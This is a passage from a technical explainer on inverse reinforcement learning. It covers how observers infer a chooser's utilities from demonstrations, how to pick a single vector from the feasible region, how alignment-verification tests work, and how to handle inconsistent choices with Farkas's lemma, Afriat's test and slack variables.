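3. Pick the demonstration that establishes the most half-spaces, then the one that adds the most new ones, until none are missing.

This is an instance of the *set cover* problem, in which the goal is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible. Finding the smallest solution can be very slow, but the greedy method works reasonably well. After any number of picks, it has covered at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best selection of that size could cover. In the grid with one grey cell, the greedy method picks only the detour.

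Brown and Niekum compared the two approaches on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action in a single state. They ran the volume method until no demonstration reduced its estimate further.

| Method | Demonstrations | Loss to the learner | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 points | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million points | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
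| Volume, 10 million points | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 |

The volume method stops too soon, and using a hundred times as many points only partly fixes this. It stops early partly because the teacher showed several equally good actions in some states, which makes the volume zero. But when Brown and Niekum used a teacher who always took the same action in each state, the method still chose too few demonstrations once there were ten or more features.

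An observer who doesn't know the utilities can't use set cover, because it starts from the teacher's policy, but set cover does give a standard for judging active IRL. Brown and Niekum compared it with three ways of picking the next state to ask about, using 100 random 10-by-10 grids. Asking where the chooser's action was hardest to predict ended up no better than asking at random. It worked better to ask for the demonstration expected to change the observer's beliefs the most, or to ask where the observer's current best guess risked the largest loss. The last method came close to the teacher's performance.

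A learner who knows they are being taught can also learn from what the teacher didn't show. If a teacher turns down a gamble with a 79% chance, the inequality implies only that $y$ is at least 0.79. But a teacher with $y = 0.95$ would have picked a better example, so $y$ is probably not much above 0.79. Brown and Niekum build this reasoning into an IRL method by favouring rewards under which the demonstrations would have been good teaching examples. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, their method learned from fewer demonstrations than a standard one. The extra inference is unsafe if the chooser isn't trying to teach, since the gamble they turned down may just have been the one they were offered.

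### When people are the observers

The same mathematics can help people understand a robot if they treat it as the chooser. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of a delivery robot that loses 1 point for each step and 3 for going through mud. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, a person can infer that mud is at least twice as bad as a step. They might then expect it to take four extra steps to avoid mud elsewhere. If it goes through the mud instead, they can infer that mud is at most four times as bad as a step.

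The usual half-spaces come from comparing the robot's route with routes that change one action and then return to the robot's policy. People are unlikely to check every such change, and some of the resulting routes make no sense under any reward, such as avoiding mud on the way out and crossing it on the way back. Lee and colleagues instead draw some weight vectors $w$ from the region the person should still consider possible, and find the best route for each. Comparing these routes with the robot's gives the half-spaces

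$$w^* \cdot \big(\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\pi_w)\big) \ge 0$$

where $w^*$ is the robot's real weight vector, which the person is trying to infer, and $\pi^*$ and $\pi_w$ are the best policies for $w^*$ and $w$. The next demonstration is the one that shrinks the region by the largest factor.

The researchers tested this on 216 people recruited online. Each person watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three simple games, then predicted the robot's route in six new layouts per game. A layout was rated hard if few of the weight vectors still in the person's region would produce the right route. The ratings were a good measure of difficulty, since people got 86% of easy layouts right, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones.

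The new way of selecting demonstrations had mixed results:

| | Standard comparisons | Comparisons with expected routes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy layouts correct | 90% | 83% |
| Hard layouts correct | 37% | 44% |

There was no significant difference overall, and the improvement on hard layouts was only just significant. People also found the new demonstrations more effortful. Introducing the features a few at a time made no detectable difference. All the sets of demonstrations left feasible regions of the same size, so a learner who used every inequality perfectly would have learned the same amount from each set. People did not learn the same amount from each, which suggests that the order and difficulty of the demonstrations matter as well as the half-spaces they imply.

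Lee, Simmons and Admoni suspected that the earlier lessons had moved on before people understood the basics, so in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) they added tests between lessons. Anyone who answered wrongly saw the right answer and another demonstration, then took more tests until they got one right.

A wrong answer can contradict inequalities the person was supposed to have learned, which would leave an exact feasible region empty. So the researchers replaced the region with a large collection of candidate weight vectors, each with its own probability. If a vector violates a new inequality, its probability falls more the further it is from the boundary, but stays above zero.

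Lee and colleagues split 206 people into three groups. One saw only demonstrations, another also took tests and saw the correct answers, and a third received the full programme. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same for all three. Compared with the best routes, the routes people predicted lost an average of 0.42, 0.29 and 0.24 points respectively, so the full programme reduced the loss by 43% compared with demonstrations alone. The middle group didn't differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two games, where the loss fell from 0.62 to 0.33. People in the full programme did not rate their own understanding of the robot any higher, so their ratings alone would not have revealed the improvement.

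### Checking an agent's values

Sometimes the observer only needs to know whether a robot's values are compatible with their own. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare this to a driving test. The tester uses their own weights to derive the half-spaces of weights under which their best actions beat all the others. If the robot's weights lie strictly inside every half-space, then every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the tester. The weights can't lie on a boundary, because the robot would then be indifferent between an action the tester approves of and one they don't.

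The tester can remove redundant half-spaces and turn each remaining one into a question about which of two routes the robot prefers. In a grid world with a goal worth 50, ordinary cells worth −1 and water worth −50, two questions are enough. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other that it would rather walk than enter the water. If the robot optimises some weighted sum of the same features and answers truthfully, passing guarantees that its values are compatible with the tester's in that environment. A compatible robot can still fail, for example if it strongly prefers one of two routes the tester likes equally.

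No finite test gives this guarantee if the tester can only watch what the robot does and doesn't assume that it optimises anything. A robot that picks one of four actions at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing ten questions with one right answer each, and adding more questions lowers that chance but never makes it zero.

People usually can't write down their own weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from answers about which of two routes was better. In a driving simulation with artificial testers, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of these used only six of the 100 questions the tester had answered. With human answers, accuracy was at most 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The human test was a small pilot in which the researchers answered the questions themselves and judged each robot by whether a single drive looked reasonable.

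If the tester can design the environments, two are enough to check a robot for every environment with the same states. The tester scales their own rewards to run from 0 to 1. In each state, the robot can stay or take a gamble between the tester's best and worst states. For a state worth $R(s)$ to the tester, the chance of the best state is

$$R(s) - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad R(s) + \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2}$$

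in the two environments, with any value below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. The robot passes if it stays in every state in the first environment and gambles in every state in the second. Its rewards, on the same scale, must then be so close to the tester's that it can never lose them more than $\varepsilon$ in total. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a state worth 0.8 calls for gambles with chances of 79.5% and 80.5%.

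Amin and Singh's procedure needs more environments for higher precision because the experimenter has to search for each reward. The tester already knows what the rewards should be, so they can go straight to the two gambles on either side of each one, as a teacher would. Each environment still requires an answer for every state, so the test is short only if the robot can reveal its whole policy at once. The proof also divides by the range of the robot's rewards, so it doesn't cover a robot that is indifferent to everything, which could pass by luck.

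## How is one utility vector, or a prediction, chosen from the region?

An observer can predict a choice without picking a utility vector if every vector in the feasible region gives the same option the highest expected utility. The chooser will take that option as long as the observer's assumptions hold. If the best option depends on the vector, the observer needs a rule for choosing a vector, and different rules can lead to different predictions.

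### Predictions that need no choice

Suppose the observer wants to predict a choice between options $a$ and $b$, which lead to the outcomes with probabilities $q(a)$ and $q(b)$. Within the feasible region $\mathcal U$, the smallest and largest possible advantages of $a$ are

$$m = \min_{u\in\mathcal U}\,\big(q(a)-q(b)\big)\cdot u \qquad\text{and}\qquad M = \max_{u\in\mathcal U}\,\big(q(a)-q(b)\big)\cdot u$$

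Finding $m$ or $M$ is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly even with thousands of unknowns. If $m$ is positive, the chooser will take $a$. If $M$ is negative, they will take $b$. Otherwise the region doesn't determine the choice.

A linear expression takes its largest and smallest values at corners of the region, so in the job-and-course example we need to check only the four corners of the trapezium: $(0, 0.5)$, $(0.3, 0.5)$, $(0.6, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$. The advantage of job Y over job X, $y - x$, is 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 at these corners. The chooser would therefore take job Y, as predicted earlier, and prefers it by at least 0.2. If the choice is between job X and a gamble with a 22.5% chance of the best outcome, the advantage of job X ranges from −0.225 to 0.375, so the chooser could take either.

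If the region is too large, fewer predictions are certain, but those that are certain are still correct. For example, someone who accepts job X must have $x \ge 0.3$, so they would also take job X over any gamble with less than a 30% chance of the best outcome. The relaxed constraint from the same choice is only $x \ge 0$, which isn't enough to make this prediction. If the region is based on wrong guesses about hidden choices, even the certain predictions can be wrong.

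The two programmes also show how strong a preference could be. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) estimates the advantage as the midpoint $(M+m)/2$, which can be wrong by at most $(M-m)/2$. In one example, a simulated person likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees, and the advantage measures how much they prefer one of two ways of driving down a road with these items on it. After six demonstrations and comparisons, the advantage could be anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. The midpoint was 0.2, the largest possible error 0.82 and the true advantage 0.39. Picking an arbitrary vector from the region would have doubled the largest possible error to 1.64.

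### The widest margin

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. In the notation of their optimality condition, the observer maximises

$$\sum_s \min_{a\ne\pi(s)}\Big[(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\Big](s)\;-\;\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|$$

among the rewards that make the policy optimal. The first term adds up how much better the chosen action is than the best rejected one in each state. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain what else the method needs. Doubling every reward would double the margin, so the observer has to set an upper limit on the rewards. The second term penalises large rewards, which favours solutions where most states have a reward of zero.

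In the example of the yearly choice to stay in job X, the margin is $10r_1 - 9r_2$. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the solution is $r_1 = 1$ and $r_2 = 0$. This makes job Y worthless, although the choice implies only that $r_1 \ge 0.9r_2$. If $\lambda$ is above 10, the penalty outweighs the margin and both rewards are zero.

For the job-and-course tree, the same idea gives the sum of the margins $0.6y - x$ and $y - 0.5$. Without a penalty, this sum is largest at the corner $(0, 1)$, where job X is as bad as the worst outcome and job Y is as good as the best. The rule therefore assumes that the chooser had strong reasons for every decision.

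Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call margin maximisation a heuristic, justified mainly when the goal is to imitate the chooser. A wide margin helps with imitation because it avoids rewards under which another policy would tie with the observed one. For the same goal, Abbeel and Ng guarantee that their learner performs nearly as well as the chooser under the chooser's reward, even if it never recovers that reward. This works because two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good whatever the weights are.

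### The middle of the region

FLUF, the method for influence diagrams, selects the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the region. Hansen and colleagues chose this rule because relaxed constraints let in vectors that can't explain the observed choices, and these are likely to be near the boundaries.

The distance from a point $p$ to the boundary of the inequality $c_k \cdot u \ge 0$ is $c_k \cdot p$ divided by the length of $c_k$. The observer therefore maximises the radius $r$ subject to

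$$c_k\cdot p \;\ge\; r\,\lVert c_k\rVert \quad\text{for every } k, \qquad r \le p_i \le 1-r \quad\text{for every } i$$

which is another linear programme. (If an inequality has a constant term, as $y - 0.5 \ge 0$ does, it goes on the left-hand side.)

In the trapezium, the circle touches the left edge, the top edge and the sloping edge. The first two give $x = r$ and $y = 1 - r$, and the sloping edge gives $0.6y - x = 1.166r$. The solution is $r = 0.217$, so the centre is at about $(0.217,\ 0.783)$.

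The circle doesn't touch the bottom edge, $y = 0.5$. If the chooser also took job Y over a gamble with a 55% chance of the best outcome, the region would shrink but the selected vector would stay the same. The rule can also fail to select a single vector. In a long region with parallel sides, the largest circle can fit in many positions. If opposite choices have reduced the region to a line segment, the largest radius is zero and every point on the segment qualifies.

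The centroid, or centre of mass, takes account of the whole region:

$$\bar u = \frac{1}{\text{vol}(\mathcal U)}\int_{\mathcal U} u\,du$$

In the trapezium, the chooser's preference for job Y over the 55% gamble would move it from about $(0.233,\ 0.778)$ to about $(0.239,\ 0.797)$.

The observer has good reason to use the centroid if they act on the chooser's behalf and consider every vector in the region equally likely. A strategy's expected utility is linear in the utilities, so its average over the region equals its value at the centroid. The strategy with the highest expected utility at the centroid therefore also has the highest average over the region.

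This argument doesn't apply to predicting what the chooser will do. If the gamble has a 23% chance of the best outcome, it is better than job X in 51% of the trapezium, but job X is better at the centroid. This is because job X is better by a larger margin, on average, in the other 49%.

### A formula for the centroid of rewards

Earlier methods approximate the centroid from random samples, but Lazzati and Metelli found an exact formula for Markov decision processes. If the chooser always takes one optimal action in each state, the centroid, after shifting and rescaling, is

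$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the chooser visits } s \text{ and takes } a\\ 0 & \text{if the chooser visits } s \text{ and doesn't take } a\\ 1/A & \text{if the chooser never visits } s\end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions.

The derivation again splits each feasible reward into a part that depends on arbitrary state values and a penalty for rejected actions. Lazzati and Metelli limit the state values to a range centred on zero, so they average zero. The penalties range from zero to a fixed maximum, so they average half the maximum. After shifting and rescaling, the average reward is 1 for chosen actions and 0 for rejected ones. In a state the chooser never visits, each of the $A$ actions is best in $1/A$ of cases.

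The observer can estimate this reward without knowing the transition probabilities. Suppose the chooser visits 20 states in total, and each run has at least a 10% chance of reaching each of them. Sixty sufficiently long runs are then enough to find the exact centroid with 95% confidence.

However, the formula rewards repeating the observed actions, whatever the chooser wanted from them. For the person who moves from the city to the country and stays there, the centroid gives a reward of 1 for leaving the city, 1 for staying in the country and 0 for the other two actions. If the road out of the city later led to a desert, a learner with this reward would still take it. Lazzati and Metelli found the same tendency in simulations. When they reversed the effects of the movement actions in a 10-by-10 grid, the resulting policies repeated the demonstrated actions as much as possible.

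For one kind of chooser who randomises, the centroid gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability. Other researchers had considered this reward for imitation and shown that it can lead to errors in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli defend it as the best choice on average when the observer has no further information. Their method so far works only when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table.

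### Starting from a prior

An observer who knows something about choosers in general can start from a prior probability distribution over utility vectors, as Chajewska and colleagues did. Each choice rules out part of the distribution, which leaves

$$p(u \mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; \begin{cases}p(u) & \text{if } u\in\mathcal U\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Instead of calculating the new distribution exactly, the observer can draw random vectors from it and count how many favour each option.

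With a uniform prior, the line $x = 0.225$ divides the trapezium in half, so the chooser is equally likely to take job X or the 22.5% gamble.

Suppose we know from experience that people tend to like job X, so we use a prior density proportional to $x$. The probability that the chooser takes job X rises to 76%, and the average value of $x$ rises to 0.321. The single most likely vector is $(0.6, 1)$, a corner where job X and applying are equally good. So the most likely vector can be quite unrepresentative, and under a uniform prior no single vector is most likely. Keeping the whole distribution avoids both problems.

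A uniform prior isn't neutral either. In the original square, it makes the observer expect, before seeing any choices, that people who would gamble after the course will accept job X more than twice as often as they apply. Lazzati and Metelli prove that uniform priors over a box of rewards can have the same bias in Markov decision processes. Their method removes the bias by limiting state values and penalties so that every policy of the relevant kind is equally likely. But treating those policies as equally likely is also an assumption about what people want, and policies that are equally likely in one environment may not be in another.

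### Acting on someone's behalf

An observer without a trustworthy prior may prefer to limit the damage from being wrong. The *regret* of a strategy is how much worse it is, for a given utility vector, than the best strategy for that vector. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{q}\ \max_{u\in\mathcal U}\ \max_{q'}\ (q'-q)\cdot u$$

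Here $q$ is the observer's strategy and $q'$ is any other strategy, both written as lists of outcome probabilities. If the result is $\delta$, no other strategy is better than the observer's by more than $\delta$, whichever vector in the region is the true one.

For the choice between job X and the 22.5% gamble, the search goes as follows:

1. The observer tries job X. The worst case is $x = 0$, with a regret of 0.225.
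2. The observer considers only that case and switches to the gamble. The worst case is now $x = 0.6$, with a regret of 0.375.
3. The observer considers both cases and takes job X with probability 0.625. The regret is about 0.141 in each case, and no other vector in the region gives a larger one, so the search stops.

If the observer can't randomise, job X is the better option, with a regret of 0.225.

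In a Markov decision process, finding the worst case is the slow step. It can't be done by working backwards, because that would let the worst-case rewards change from one step to the next, whereas the real rewards stay the same. Regan and Boutilier instead find the worst reward and the best policy for it together, using a programme in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) notes that computing the minimax-regret policy is intractable in general, and presents a method for finding all the policies that are optimal for some reward. The method's running time grows only in proportion to the number of such policies, but that number may be very large.

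Most earlier work on imprecise Markov decision processes used *maximin*, which picks the policy with the best worst-case value. Maximin would pick the gamble over job X, because the gamble is always worth 0.225 and job X could be worth nothing. It would still pick the gamble if the gamble had only a 1% chance of the best outcome. Regan and Boutilier regard such policies as too conservative. Regret counts a bad result against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same rewards.

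### The rules compared

Each rule favours a gamble over job X if the gamble's chance of the best outcome is above the threshold that the rule implies. The errors and losses below assume that the real vector is equally likely to be anywhere in the trapezium, and that the gamble's chance of the best outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Threshold | Wrong choices | Average loss | Largest loss |
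|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest margin, or maximin | 0 | 23.3% | 0.0375 | 0.6 |
| Largest circle | 0.217 | 12.1% | 0.0104 | 0.383 |
| Likelier choice under a uniform prior | 0.225 | 12.1% | 0.0103 | 0.375 |
| Centroid | 0.233 | 12.1% | 0.0103 | 0.367 |
| Minimax regret, without randomising | 0.3 | 13.3% | 0.0125 | 0.3 |

With a 22.5% gamble, the centre of the largest circle predicts that the chooser will gamble, the centroid predicts job X, and the uniform prior gives even odds. But the circle's centre and the centroid disagree only about gambles with a chance between 21.7% and 23.3%, so the choice between them hardly matters here. Picking a corner of the region nearly doubles the number of errors. Minimax regret makes slightly more errors than the two centres but has a smaller worst case.

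The rules can all give the same prediction and still be wrong. If the chance of getting into the course drops to 40%, every rule in the table predicts that the chooser will apply, but the utility vectors in a third of the trapezium imply accepting job X. Reporting only the prediction from a selected vector hides this uncertainty, so it helps to check first whether every vector in the region gives the same prediction.

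### Units and features

The largest circle depends on the units in which the observer measures the unknowns. If the observer uses the value of applying, $0.6y$, as the second unknown instead of $y$, the region contains the same choosers but is compressed vertically. The largest circle now has a radius of 0.15, and its center can have any $x$ from 0.15 to 0.238, so the rule no longer gives a definite answer about the 22.5% gamble.

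The problem is worse for feature weights, which rarely share a natural scale. A weight per thousand pounds is a thousand times larger than a weight per pound. Changing the unit changes which sphere is largest, and would also change the size of Ng and Russell's penalty on that weight if the observer applied the penalty to weights.

The centroid isn't affected by a change of units, but it does depend on the choice of features. Suppose the observer takes $y$ to be the average of two unknowns, one for job Y's pay and one for how interesting it is, each between 0 and 1. A uniform prior over these two unknowns makes middling values of $y$ more likely than extreme ones. The average value of $x$ among the remaining vectors falls from 0.233 to 0.206, so the centroid now favours the 22.5% gamble. The probability that the chooser gambles rises from 50% to 56%. Both predictions change even though the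 observer has only described job Y in more detail and has learned nothing new about the chooser.

Certain predictions and minimax regret avoid both problems, because they depend only on which utilities are possible and not on how the observer describes them. Minimax regret is an exception when the scale of the weights isn't fixed. The region is then a cone and the largest regret can be infinite, so the observer has to limit the weights. The usual choice is a box, and Lazzati and Metelli point out that it isn't clear what bias this introduces.

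### When a prior is worth having

The case for using a prior is strongest when the observer has data on similar people facing similar outcomes. Chajewska and Koller learn a prior from a database of other people's utilities, which can have gaps. They assume that the population consists of several groups, each with its own bell-shaped distribution of utilities, and learn the groups from the data. The observer can then infer a lot about the rest of a new person's utilities from a few answers. Such a prior is most useful early on, when the region is still large, and for observers who need probabilities, not just a best guess.

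A prior doesn't change a prediction that is already certain, and it matters less once many varied choices have left only a small region. Without relevant data, an observer who has to act for someone can use minimax regret, and one who only has to predict can report the range of possibilities.

A bad prior does the most damage where the choices can never correct it. If the prior wrongly implies that people who apply for the course and take job Y nearly always dislike job X, the observer will keep predicting that they would rather gamble, until someone offers them that choice.

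## What if no utility vector fits all the choices?

Real people make mistakes and change their minds, and their choices can then imply inequalities that no utility vector satisfies together.

Suppose the chooser in the job-and-course example applies for the course and takes job Y, so $y \ge 0.5$ and $x \le 0.6y$. They later choose job X over a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, which implies $x \ge 0.7$. But $y$ is at most 1, so $x$ is at most 0.6, and the feasible region is empty.

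### Proving a contradiction

With two unknowns, the observer can see the contradiction on a diagram. With a hundred unknowns, they can prove it by multiplying the inequalities by positive numbers and adding them up:

$$1\times(0.6y - x) \;+\; 1\times(x - 0.7) \;+\; 0.6\times(1 - y) \;=\; -0.1$$

Each bracket has to be at least 0, so the sum should be too, but it is −0.1 whatever $x$ and $y$ are. According to *Farkas's lemma*, which Gyula Farkas published in 1902, a finite list of weak linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative multiples of them add up to a false statement about numbers, such as −0.1 ≥ 0. So a proof of this kind exists whenever no utility vector fits the choices, and the observer can find the multipliers by linear programming.

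The multipliers also help locate the problem. Dropping any of the three inequalities in the sum would resolve it, but dropping the choice of job Y over the gamble that followed the course wouldn't, because that choice isn't in the sum. One of the three, $y \le 1$, comes from the observer's assumption that no outcome is better than the one they labelled best, not from a choice. If job Y were worth 1.2, then $x = 0.7$ would fit everything the chooser did.

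If the observer hasn't fixed the scale, contradictory choices may still leave a vector in the region. Let $b$ and $w$ be the unknown utilities of the best and worst outcomes. The same sum then gives $0.1(w - b) \ge 0$, so the best outcome is no better than the worst and all four utilities must be equal. Nielsen and Jensen warn that the older methods may find only this trivial vector when behaviour is inconsistent.

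### Afriat's test

Economists have used a similar test on shoppers since 1967, when Sydney Afriat worked out which purchases could come from maximising a utility function.

Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper spends £5 on one apple and two pears. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends £5 on two apples and one pear. In each week the other week's basket would have cost only £4. The shopper therefore seems to prefer each basket to the other.

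Afriat's test has two unknowns for each purchase $t$: the utility $U_t$ of the basket and a positive number $\lambda_t$, the value of an extra pound at the time. For every pair of purchases,

$$U_s \;\le\; U_t + \lambda_t\,(\text{cost of basket } s \text{ at prices } t \;-\; \text{cost of basket } t)$$

Afriat proved that these inequalities have a solution exactly when some utility function that increases with the amount of goods explains all the purchases. In this case, the inequalities are $U_2 \le U_1 - \lambda_1$ and $U_1 \le U_2 - \lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is false, so no such function exists.

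Afriat later proposed measuring a shopper's inconsistency by the share of the budget they could be wasting. This shopper's purchases become consistent if we allow for 20% waste, since £4 is 80% of £5.

*Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (2025) combines this branch of economics with IRL. Its algorithm, PEARL, looks for the utility function of a given form that best explains a consumer's purchases. PEARL outperformed the benchmark on simulated data with and without noise.

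### The smallest mistakes that fit

The observer can measure waste in the job-and-course example by letting every choice fall short by some amount $s$, known as *slack*:

$$y \ge 0.5 - s, \qquad 0.6y - x \ge -s, \qquad x - 0.7 \ge -s$$

Adding the inequalities as before gives $2s \ge 0.1$, so the smallest slack that restores consistency is 0.05. At that value, the only solution is $x = 0.65$ and $y = 1$. With those utilities, the chooser lost 0.05 by applying for the course and another 0.05 by turning down the gamble.

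This is a lower limit on the chooser's largest mistake, not an estimate of it. Someone with $x = 0.2$ and $y = 0.6$ would have been right to apply and to take job Y, but would then have made one mistake worth 0.5. The single point at $s = 0.05$ is therefore misleadingly precise. Allowing a slack of 0.1 gives a region of area 0.008, and a slack of 0.2 gives a region of area 0.075.

The observer could also give each choice its own slack and minimise the total. In the example the minimum total is 0.1 however it is divided between the two choices, so $x$ can be anything from 0.6 to 0.7. With many choices, minimising the total tends to put large slacks on a few of them, while minimising the largest slack spreads the slack more evenly. Both are linear programmes. Finding the smallest number of choices to throw out is much harder, and nobody knows an efficient general method.

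*Resolving von Neumann Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* considers a similar repair for people whose stated preferences are circular. It represents the preferences as arrows between options and looks for the fewest changes that produce a consistent ranking. The approach works for definite outcomes, but the author considers two ways of extending it to lotteries and finds neither satisfactory.

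In a decision tree, a mistake at a later decision can make a correct earlier decision look wrong. A chooser with $x = 0.28$ and $y = 0.45$ should apply, intending to gamble, because that is worth 0.3. If they get in and take job Y by mistake, the observer values applying at $0.6 \times 0.45 = 0.27$ and concludes that applying was a mistake too. Some of the methods below avoid this by limiting the loss from the whole strategy.

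### Deciding which choices to distrust

An observer who discards the earlier choices in the example is left with only $x \ge 0.7$ and predicts that the chooser would now accept job X. An observer who discards the latest choice is left with the trapezium and predicts that the chooser would apply again. The right prediction depends on why the choices conflict.

Nielsen and Jensen treat inconsistent choices as random deviations and present two algorithms. The first learns from a whole batch of observations. The second adapts as observations arrive and suits choosers whose preferences change over time. In their tests, the estimates from both algorithms moved towards the true utilities even with very few observations.

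Hansen and colleagues distinguish three causes of conflict: *drift*, where utilities change gradually; *fluctuation*, where they change suddenly and by a lot; and *noise*, where they don't change but some observations are wrong, for example because of a faulty sensor. Under drift or fluctuation, the oldest observations are the least trustworthy, so the two imputing methods, which guess hidden choices, delete whole observations, starting with the oldest, until some utility vector fits the rest.

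FLUF, which relaxes constraints instead of guessing, has two rules for deleting single inequalities. "Always Guilty" removes them in order of age. "Innocent Until Proven Guilty" looks for the ones that cause the conflict. When the region is empty, the largest sphere has shrunk to a point, and the possible causes are the inequalities whose boundaries pass through that point. This rule wouldn't work for the imputing methods, because the boundaries of all their inequalities pass through the vectors of equal utilities, so every inequality would be a possible cause. The two rules did about equally well in earlier tests, except that Always Guilty recovered faster from a sudden change.

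A gentler option is to weaken inequalities as they age. Hansen and colleagues reduce each negative coefficient by a tenth of its original size with every new observation, so an inequality rules out nothing after ten more observations. In the example, $0.6y \ge x$ becomes $0.6y \ge 0.9x$ after one new observation, which still conflicts with $x \ge 0.7$. After two, it becomes $0.6y \ge 0.8x$, which leaves a small triangle near $x = 0.7$ and $y = 1$.

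They tested these rules on the problem with 25 utilities from their earlier experiments.

In the drift experiments, each utility moved by up to 0.01 between observations. When the utilities kept moving in the same direction, the predicted strategies were worth between 0.92 and 0.96 after about 80 observations. The methods did worse when the utilities moved at random. In both cases, the imputing methods predicted about 80% of early decisions correctly and FLUF about 60%, while all three predicted about 60% of late ones correctly. On average, the methods had deleted all but about ten observations. Weakening old inequalities made no significant difference, but the experimenters tried this only on drift within 20% of the original utilities.

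In the fluctuation case, the utilities changed once, after 100 observations, so that the chooser acted differently in at least a third of situations. Accuracy on the late decision fell to 20% and took about 30 observations to recover. Weakening helped here. With it, expected utility fell to about 0.83 but returned to 0.96 within five observations, although before the change it had been about 0.02 lower than with deletion. The early decision also became unusually easy to predict, because the new utilities made the same option best in every situation.

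The rule for handling noise removes one observation at a time, puts it back if the conflict remains, and tries another. It starts with the oldest, in case an early error has gone unnoticed, but after a set number of conflicts it starts with the newest. In experiments where each observation had a 5% chance of being corrupted, the imputing methods with this rule reached an expected utility of 0.99 after about 40 observations and stayed there. Without the rule, Utility Iteration varied between about 0.96 and 0.99.

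These results depend on the experimenters knowing which kind of change to expect. If preferences drift and the records also contain errors, the oldest and newest observations are both suspect. Hansen and colleagues suggest blaming new observations until conflicts occur more often than the known error rate would explain, but they didn't test this.

### Weighting vectors instead of excluding them

Another approach is to assume that the chooser makes mistakes at random, and that costly mistakes are rarer. A common model gives the probability of choosing option $a$ over option $b$ as

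$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(EU_a - EU_b)}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliable the chooser is. If $\beta = 0$, they choose at random. As $\beta$ grows, they take the better option almost every time, and the model approaches the original inequalities. With $\beta = 20$, they make a mistake that costs 0.05 about 27% of the time and one that costs 0.4 about once in 3,000 choices.

A choice now makes some vectors less likely but excludes none, so the set of possible vectors can't become empty. In the example, if applying is worth $0.6y$ and $\beta = 20$, the three choices are again most likely under $x = 0.65$ and $y = 1$. They are about 220 times more likely under this vector than under $x = 0.3$ and $y = 0.8$, a point inside the old trapezium.

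Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced *Bayesian IRL* in 2007. It combines these likelihoods with a prior to produce a probability distribution over rewards. *Maximum-entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, gives a single answer. It finds the most random behaviour that matches the observed statistics. In the version Kim and colleagues describe, this amounts to finding the reward that makes the observed actions most likely.

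Log-likelihoods add up across demonstrators, so many poor choosers can outweigh a good one. Kim and colleagues prove this with a problem that has just two actions, where the first is better. Suppose one good demonstrator takes the first action 90% of the time, and several bad ones always take the second. The model uses $\beta = 10$ for the good demonstrator and $\beta = 1$ for the others, and the two rewards are non-negative and add up to one. Then 24 bad demonstrators are enough to make the most likely reward favor the second action by more than 0.5. This happens because $\beta = 1$ treats the bad demonstrators as less reliable, but still assumes that they choose the better action more often than not.

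They prove a similar result for methods that learn from rankings. In their example, two mediocre demonstrators and a good one are each ranked above a bad one. The fitted reward goes entirely to the action that the mediocre pair prefer, because that explains two comparisons instead of one. This example is less damaging, since the rankings don't include the fact that the good demonstrator beats the mediocre ones.

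### Limits on each demonstrator's loss

Kim and colleagues return to exact constraints without assuming anyone chooses perfectly. All the demonstrators want the same thing, and each has a declared limit on how much they lose compared with the best policy. Each limit gives a set of feasible rewards, and the observer keeps those in every set.

Suppose two people with the same utilities face the job-and-course tree. One applies and takes job Y, and the other accepts job X. Each loses at most 0.05. The first person's limit gives

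$$x \le 0.6y + 0.05, \qquad y \ge 0.417$$

and the second person's gives

$$x \ge 0.6y - 0.05, \qquad x \ge 0.25$$

The first two inequalities leave an area of 0.277 and the second two leave 0.675, but together they leave only 0.056, a quarter of the area of the trapezium that a perfect chooser leaves. The two people chose differently and neither lost much by their choice, so job X and applying for the course must be worth nearly the same.

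In a Markov decision process, let $d_k$ be the occupancy measure of demonstrator $k$, meaning the discounted share of time they spend on each action in each state, and let $\varepsilon_k$ be their limit. The earlier linear description of the feasible reward set needs only one change. Its equation becomes an inequality for each demonstrator:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s p_0(s)\,v(s) - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a) \ \le\ \varepsilon_k$$

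The value of the best plan doesn't depend on who is demonstrating, so the same $v$ works for every demonstrator. Twenty demonstrators therefore add only 20 inequalities.

#### When another demonstrator helps

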